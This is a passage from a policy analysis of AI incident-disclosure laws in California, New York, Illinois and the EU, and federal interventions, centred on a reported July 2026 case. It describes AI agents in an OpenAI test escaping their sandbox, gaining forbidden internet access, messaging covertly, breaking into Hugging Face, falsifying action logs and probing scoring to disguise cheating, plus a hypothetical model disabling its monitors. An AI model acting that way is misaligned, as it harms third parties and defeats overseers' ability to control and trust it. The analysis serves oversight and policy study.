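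Narayanan and Kapoor name recursive self-improvement as a result that would count against their view. This matters because a view that no result could change would not help a government learn which scenario it is in. Narayanan also regards recursive self-improvement as the point at which human control could break down, and as a better target for regulation than superintelligence or computing power. *AI 2027* treats it as the event to watch for too, because it expects recursive self-improvement to start the takeoff.

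The observation that would best distinguish the camps may therefore come too late. METR dates Anthropic's acceleration from October 2025, but the public first read METR's estimate 13 months later. Embedded assessors could shorten that delay. But if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, another 13-month delay could last until after AI had replaced the researchers whose work the assessors were measuring.

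## What disclosure laws collect and what they let governments do

A disclosure law can help officials learn sooner about changes inside an AI company. California's SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) took effect in January 2026. The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later. New York and Illinois have passed laws that were inspired by SB 53, according to Ziosi and colleagues' Carnegie report. Both take effect on 1 January 2027, although the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the Illinois provisions take effect in two stages.

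### Four laws compared

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations; no revenue threshold |
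| Reportable incident | Catastrophic harm; loss of control or theft of a model that causes death or injury; some deception by a model | Much the same as California | Modelled on California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
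| Who sees the report | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and attorney general | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
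| Power to order a change, delay or withdrawal | None | None | None | Yes |

The three state laws have much in common. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that California and New York require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. New York's legislators had wanted more, but the final text omits independent audits and whistleblower protections and lowers the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The table gives the lower fines as reported in eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that Illinois, alone among the three, requires large developers to undergo annual audits by independent third parties, starting in 2028.

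CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, finds that the strictest state bills failed and that those that passed were modest and mirrored what companies already did. This helps explain why they passed, but it also limits what they can reveal. SB 53 notes that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and gives inconsistent reporting as the reason for a legal duty. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but it doesn't settle what officials should do with the disclosures they receive.

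The strictest reporting deadline may apply nationally in practice. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* predicts that many developers will follow the toughest common standard wherever their customers are. If they do, their working deadline would become 72 hours in January 2027, even for incidents that California gives them 15 days to report.

### What counts as an incident

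SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

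Developers have to report harm from such a catastrophe. They also have to report any loss of control of a model, or any theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to its weights, that kills or injures someone. Finally, they have to report cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

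So deception is the only thing a developer must report before anybody has come to harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a leading model and quietly used them for research, SB 53 would not require a report. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to state officials, the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face did not reach the threshold. The law contains a wider definition that includes thefts causing only property damage, but uses it only to decide which employees qualify as protected whistleblowers.

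With such a high threshold, an empty register is only weak evidence that a takeoff is not close. Suppose the chance of a reportable incident in a given year is 10% if a takeoff is close and 2% if it is not. A year without reports would then lower a government's estimate of the chance that a takeoff is close only from 30% to 28%. If the law also covered near misses, and the chances of a report were 90% and 30%, a year without reports would lower the estimate to about 6%, assuming that companies reported honestly.

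The reports will also contain little information. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the event involved internal use of a model. Morrison Foerster lists the same four items for New York. Neither list includes the cause, which an official would need to distinguish a malicious user from a model acting against its operator's wishes.

European rules cover more incidents. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident has no minimum number of victims and includes serious harm to property or the environment as well as to people. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases in which a model copies its own weights to an unauthorized location. Signatories have five days to report these breaches and two days to report a serious disruption of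 critical infrastructure. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show compliance another way.

SB 53 collects better information about what happens inside companies. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Since a takeoff would probably begin with unreleased models, these summaries could give an earlier warning than any incident report. The AI Act's duties attach mainly to models that a company places on the European market, and it is less clear how far they apply to models used only for the developer's own research. But because California's summaries are about risk, a developer can write one without stating how much AI is speeding up its research, which is the figure Cotra most wants to see.

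Employees are another possible source of information, but SB 53 protects those who report a substantial danger only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this narrow eligibility to late amendments. An engineer on a product team who found the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

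### Penalties for silence and powers to act

A penalty for failing to report gives a company a reason to tell officials the truth on time, but officials need a separate power to change what the company does next. Suppose a developer discovers that its newest model has been disabling the software that monitors it, concludes that this materially raises the risk of catastrophe, and reports it to California's Office of Emergency Services within a week. The developer has complied with SB 53's reporting rule. The office must review the report and may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. SB 53 does not let the office order the developer to repair the model, delay its release or withdraw it. If the developer had hidden the incident, the attorney general could have sued for up to $1 million.

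The New York and Illinois laws also contain only the first kind of power. Akerman, a law firm, likens the Illinois law to federal securities law, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves others to judge it. The comparison is fair, but people who might be harmed by an AI model have no equivalent to selling their shares, as investors can when they dislike what they read. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's new office will at least be able to write rules, which should make the state's reporting requirements easier to adjust than California's.

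Officials would learn more from the Illinois audits than from a company's own account, though perhaps not much more than the public learns. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says a developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report and send it to the state within 30 days of receiving the report. Crowell & Moring instead describes a duty to provide the report when officials ask. If the state receives only the redacted version, officials may have to judge a model without the most useful evidence.

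SB 53 does put some legal force behind developers' own if-then commitments. A large developer that fails to follow its published safety framework faces the same fine as one that fails to report. If it has committed in the framework to holding back a model until certain safeguards are ready, releasing the model early breaks the law. But the developer can revise the framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

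An accusation against OpenAI shows how this part of the law might work. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of releasing new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. Outsiders could make the accusation because OpenAI's commitments were public, but only the attorney general can sue for the penalty under SB 53.

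The maximum fine of $1 million is small, at 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. The EU's maximum of 3% would be $600 million for the larger company. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents in California, but the penalty clause covers only large ones, so a small developer that doesn't report faces no fine under SB 53. A low fine may still be enough to obtain reports, because California keeps them confidential and filing one takes little work. But it is unlikely to stop a company from releasing a model that it expects to earn hundreds of millions of dollars.

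*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes how lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill, which lost safety and liability provisions. Stronger liability would have given courts some of the power that the Office of Emergency Services lacks, but they could have used it only after someone had been hurt.

The EU has both kinds of power. The Commission can demand documents from a developer, and can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough or if its panel of independent scientists issues an alert. If the evaluation gives serious and substantiated reason to fear a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce it. It can also ask for the model to be restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and can fine a developer that refuses. Before doing any of this, it may open a dialogue and make the developer's promises binding.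 In the earlier formula, a reporting penalty can improve *a* and *T*, the accuracy and timeliness of a warning, but only a power to intervene, like the Commission's, directly raises *L*, the chance that a government can respond.

Even this power is limited in a takeoff. If the EU removes a model from the European market, an American company can still use that model to build the next one. The EU's powers are therefore much better suited to dealing with dangerous products than with automated research on another continent.

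California may gain stronger powers. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations the state published in November 2026 for mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) adds that the deadline for most incident reports would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. Most of these proposals would need new legislation.

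### How SB 53 is meant to learn

SB 53 requires three annual reports that could inform later laws. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must produce a similar summary of reports from employees. The Department of Technology must review recent evidence and recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

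Those definitions will need attention. Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models and a narrow one misses dangerous ones. A fixed computing-power threshold also becomes a worse guide to a model's abilities as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years, far below California's threshold. Under the law, the department should prefer definitions that a developer can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. A developer can apply a computing-power threshold before training, but might not be able to apply a measure of dangerous capability, since nobody knows what a model can do until it exists.

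The list of definitions that the department must review leaves out "critical safety incident" and "catastrophic risk", the two terms that determine what companies must report. The legislature can still amend them at any time. If the incident threshold is too high, the annual summaries will not show this clearly, because companies do not have to report the events that would prove it.

The quarterly summaries on internal use have a similar problem. The law limits them to officials with a specific need to know and exempts them from public records requests. It explicitly allows the state to forward incident reports and employee reports to the legislature and the federal government, but has no such provision for the internal-use summaries. The annual summary covers only incidents. So the law doesn't say how the documents most likely to contain early signs of a takeoff would reach the legislators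 who could respond. The governor or the legislature could fix this without asking companies for anything new.

The annual schedule suits slow change, but an incident in late January 2027 might first appear in the summary of January 2028, by which time the models involved could be several generations old. Officials can forward an urgent report sooner, but only if someone recognises that it is urgent. Ziosi and colleagues consider how to sort incident reports one of the main choices California still has to make, along with how much detail to require in safety frameworks. They also want the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, so the office already has some of the expertise it needs.

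### Federal powers borrowed from other laws

The US federal government has no equivalent of SB 53, but in 2026 it intervened more forcefully than any state. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

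Congress wrote export controls to govern who may receive sensitive technology, particularly abroad. They can halt a product quickly, but they are poorly suited to dangers that can arise without a model leaving the country, such as an American company losing control of its own system.

No disclosure law guaranteed that the government would receive the information behind the June order. Of the three state laws, only SB 53 was in force, and at most it could have supplied an incident report that California chose to forward. The department might have relied on government testing, intelligence or information that Anthropic volunteered. Export-control law does not generally require it to publish such evidence, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the order responded to a real danger or whether lifting it was safe. Whitford reported in July that companies and policy groups were already worried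 about this secrecy. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) found that the administration was still withholding details of the voluntary framework.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relied on a different law, its long-standing authority over unfair and deceptive business practices. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), it reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC already had the power to act and used it to get information, whereas supporters of disclosure laws usually expect information to come first and lead to the power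 to act.

Besides collecting documents, the FTC can require changes to a company's products. In a 2021 settlement, it made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial-recognition models it had built with customers' pictures. Anthropic has acknowledged that the current investigation could lead to changes in how it designs its models. Published safety frameworks could help the agency, because a company that breaks a public promise about safety may have deceived its customers. But the FTC generally keeps what it obtains in an investigation confidential, so researchers trying to predict how AI will develop would learn little unless the case reached a court or a settlement.

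California has therefore set up ways to collect information but few powers to act on it, while federal agencies have used strong powers on evidence that the public mostly cannot see. Combining the two would be difficult. According to CSIS, the federal government's stated aim is a national framework that overrides the differing state laws. SB 53 already allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, even one that does not require reports to be sent to California. If the federal government adopted such a rule and did not share the reports, California could lose the evidence that SB 53 was supposed to collect.

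## Whether disclosure led to action after the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The public heard about the break-in within days, and detailed reports followed within six weeks. The case is a rare chance to see what people do with information about a serious AI incident, and how much their response depends on powers they already have.

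### Who learned what, and when

OpenAI had warnings well before the attack. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), an internal team noticed around 26 May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents had gained forbidden access to the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a test of hacking skills but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. It took the service offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders of that response did not realise how significant the agents' messages were.

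| Date in 2026 | What became known | To whom | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet | A team inside OpenAI | Its own observation |
| 27 June to 5 July | Agents were breaking into OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI's security staff | Alerts and an outage |
| By 13 July | An AI system had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Its own monitoring |
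| 16 July | The break-in, but not whose AI was responsible | The public | Hugging Face's announcement |
| 20 July | The agents were probably OpenAI's | Both companies | Matching stolen credentials |
| 21 July | OpenAI's responsibility | The public | OpenAI's announcement |
| 26 August | Detailed accounts of the agents' behaviour and OpenAI's response | The public | Reports by OpenAI and by outside investigators |
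| 4 September | OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki in May and June | The public | Independent researchers |

When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had reported the break-in to law enforcement but did not know which model had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, writing as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI began to investigate only on 19 July, when an alert about its own network prompted it to. It found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

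Hugging Face, the victim, therefore told the public about the attack before OpenAI, the company responsible, knew of it. Hugging Face also published the first detailed account, a 23-page report, at the end of July, when OpenAI added only seven bullet points to its earlier announcement (Fortune, 2026).

People inside OpenAI noticed the problem about six weeks before the attack, and the company had the power to stop its own tests. The early warnings failed because the staff who saw them did not think they justified stopping, and the leaders who dealt with the outage did not have all the relevant information.

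### Why California received no report

On 10 August a California Assembly committee held a hearing on the attack. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told the committee that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Pho's article for Mission Local. It did not count as a reportable loss of control because nobody was hurt. Legislators had weakened a duty to report hacking before they passed the law in 2025, according to Winshell's article for the San Francisco Public Press.

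SB 53 also covers some cases of a model deceiving its developer. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI ran. That reading may be too broad, because the exclusion is for tests designed to provoke deception and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. Outside investigators later found that the agents had worked on ways to falsify the records of their actions. Someone could argue that this was reportable if it also showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The state had given its view 16 days before the investigators published that finding. The attorney general has announced an investigation into the attack.

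If SB 53 had required OpenAI to report the attack, it would have made little difference to what the public knew. The law allows 15 days from discovery, so OpenAI would have had until 4 August to send the state a confidential report, two weeks after it voluntarily told the public. A duty to report near misses might have mattered more. If OpenAI had been required to report any forbidden internet access by a model under test, a report on what its team saw around 26 May would have been due by about 10 June, a month before the attack. For that report to make a difference, an official would have had to take it more seriously than OpenAI's own staff did, and even then would have had no power under SB 53 to stop the tests.

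Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut models down. Wiener was running for Congress when he said this and had an interest in being proved right. Audits might have exposed OpenAI's poor handling of early warnings, but an annual audit could easily have missed events that unfolded over a few weeks. The shutdown requirement would have added little, since OpenAI could already stop the tests and did so once it understood what was happening.

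### The outside investigation

OpenAI let three people investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. They were due to spend two days at OpenAI, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about gaps in the data, and they spent six days there in total. By the end they had about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

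The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out both the first warnings in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators' remit also did not include judging OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem.

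These limits matter because the most important question for policy is why OpenAI did not act on what it knew, and the only detailed answer comes from OpenAI and has not been checked by any outsider. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company admits that weaknesses in its response to early warnings contributed to the incident, and that it should have acted sooner on some of them.

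OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

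The investigators write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of entry, like those who examine air crashes, would have less reason to worry about losing access.

The three investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. They found that the agents made errors, which went unnoticed for some time. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two that had taken part in the attack. They had no access to the other, an unreleased research model that was mainly responsible for the attack.

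Even so, the report added estimates that about 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. It also corrected OpenAI's July explanation that its models broke in to get the answers to a test. The investigators concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and broke in mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained small falsifications by the agents. This matters for the design of reporting laws because a developer's own logs may be unreliable evidence of what its agents did.

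OpenAI's report covers a longer period and describes the company's response, which the investigators could not examine. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omits the exact instructions the company gave its agents.

### Talk, proposals and voluntary changes

By early December, the main responses to the incident had not produced a new binding rule on AI developers.

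| Response | Kind | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Letter from 1,386 employees of AI companies, 28 July | Talk | Anthropic's chief executive, who signed it, was still calling for legislation on 30 November |
| Industry pledge on defence against AI cyberattacks, 27 August | Talk | Contains no binding commitments |
| AI Kill Switch Act, 23 July | Proposal | In a House committee |
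| FRONTIER Act, 23 July | Proposal | A sponsor has outlined changes but not published a new text |
| OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53, 21 August | Proposal | California has recommended wider changes, most of which need legislation |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September | Proposal | Not law |
| Disclosures by other laboratories, from 30 July | Voluntary change | More incidents have come to light since |
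| OpenAI's changes to training and testing, from July | Voluntary change | Its Astra models have since reached the public |

In their letter, the employees called on Washington to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists the letter among the responses to the incident. The letter appeared a week after OpenAI's announcement, but it was about the automation of AI research, which had worried many of the signatories for years. The incident may have affected the letter's timing and how many people signed it more than its content.

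The AI Kill Switch Act would do most to supply a missing power to act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous AI system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) announced the bill two days after OpenAI accepted responsibility, but the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face first disclosed the incident to the public, according to DeepLearning.AI's analysis *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports, also drew on an earlier draft, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The sponsors of both bills had started work without the incident, though it gave the bills publicity.

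The Kill Switch Act would not have required OpenAI to report the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The model mainly responsible was unreleased, and the attack began in a test. The bill therefore repeats a gap in SB 53 that the incident exposed. Its prospects have improved because House Democrats elected Lieu to their leadership on 18 November and he wants it passed before the new Congress meets in January.

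OpenAI's request to California is a more direct result of the incident. The company lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that it now wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. That would cover the attack on Hugging Face but would not obviously cover the warnings in May and June, when the known damage was to OpenAI's own systems, although OpenAI also asked for stronger rules on internal security.

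Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes the head of an AI control company who thinks the changes may be necessary but would also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, because they would find monitoring harder to afford. Congress could block the changes. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in areas including incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep more protective laws.

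Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar cited the incident when they announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator set safety rules. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress, as Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026) reports that Sanders renewed the call for a pause and a ban in early December.

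Members of Congress also sought more information. Thirty House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions on 10 August, and Casar later called its answers insufficient. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September. Pho reports that such demands had achieved little by then. OpenAI had to explain itself in public, but the House Democrats could not force it to hand over records because they were in the minority. They will be able to use committee subpoenas when they take control in January 2027, so the information from July may become more useful then.

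Disclosures by other laboratories are the best evidence that one report can lead to others. On 30 July Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real companies' systems, which it blamed on a mistake by an outside evaluator. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test. Meta also disclosed incidents. Anthropic's figure is about 1 case in 47,000 runs and the institute's is about 1 run in 12, but this doesn't show that Anthropic's models were safer, because the tests were too different. Researchers could make better comparisons if laboratories reported the same kinds of event from the same kinds of test.

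OpenAI changed the most. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It also paused some training of models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. It now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This if-then commitment reverses the presumption of 27 June, when staff let a test continue because nothing seemed to require stopping it. OpenAI calculates that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

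These changes took time and computing power, so OpenAI did more than make statements. But OpenAI can reverse them, and the incident was not their only cause. OpenAI attributes its stronger safeguards partly to the capabilities of Astra, which was then still in development. By mid-November, Epoch AI was assessing a publicly released successor in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

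### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. The July incident may still have influenced it indirectly, since Amodei had signed the employees' letter that month and published the first *Pacing the Frontier* essay in September, when the attack was a major topic of debate. Earlier in November, METR had also published its estimate of how much AI progress had sped up at Anthropic. If that report contributed, the delay would be evidence for outside assessment more than for incident reporting.

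The six-week delay may also achieve little. The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5–7% of the delay. One likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. If the estimate is right, even a company that controls its own training schedule and chooses to delay one training run may gain very little time.

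### Two ways to read the case

Supporters of information policies can point out that the disclosures had an effect without a new law giving anyone power over OpenAI. Hugging Face's announcement helped the two companies work out what had happened. After OpenAI admitted responsibility, other AI executives pressed it for details, and it promised a full technical report (Fortune, 24 July 2026). Other laboratories searched their own records. A company that had opposed SB 53 asked for a stronger version, and members of Congress from both parties had a concrete example to support their bills. Much of this resembles the Toxics Release Inventory, whose data gave people who already wanted stricter rules a better case for them.

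The evidence about public opinion is weaker. 80,000 Hours cites a YouGov poll from September in which half of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race. Without a comparable poll from before July, this result does not show that the incident changed anyone's mind.

On a sceptical reading, information laws contributed almost nothing. The first public facts came from the victim, Hugging Face, and most of the rest came from OpenAI or from investigators it chose to admit. This worked because Hugging Face had a capable security team and a reason to speak. The owners of the German wiki were less well placed. OpenAI's agents made about 17,000 edits to it in May and June, but the public learned who was responsible only in September. There may be other incidents whose victims never noticed. OpenAI deserves some credit for candour. On 20 July, the day before it accepted responsibility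 for the attack, it volunteered that another unreleased model had escaped from a test and posted on GitHub. But under a system that relies on candour, companies with more to hide will disclose less.

On this reading, the responses also fit the objection about levers. OpenAI could change its own tests and did so within days, while Congress and California had to create new powers and were still discussing them more than four months later. That is a short time for a legislature, and a law passed in 2027 could still change this conclusion. But if AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues forecast, such a delay would take up much of the time available to respond.

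The incident is a poor test of whether information can reveal which future is arriving, because both camps already expected AI systems to misbehave and had little reason to change their forecasts. The agents' skill and coordination may be somewhat stronger evidence for rapid progress, but hacking ability does not show how quickly AI is automating research. People mainly learned that testing needed better safeguards, which would be worth knowing in either future.

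No one can observe what would have happened that summer without the disclosures. The nearest comparison is within OpenAI, which kept testing after the warnings of May and June but shut down the model involved within a week of the alert on 19 July. Publicity may explain some of that difference, but OpenAI had begun stopping the tests by 20 July, a day before it told the public anything, and by then it knew of a far more serious breach than the one its staff had seen in May. It might have done much the same if nobody outside the two companies had heard about the attack.
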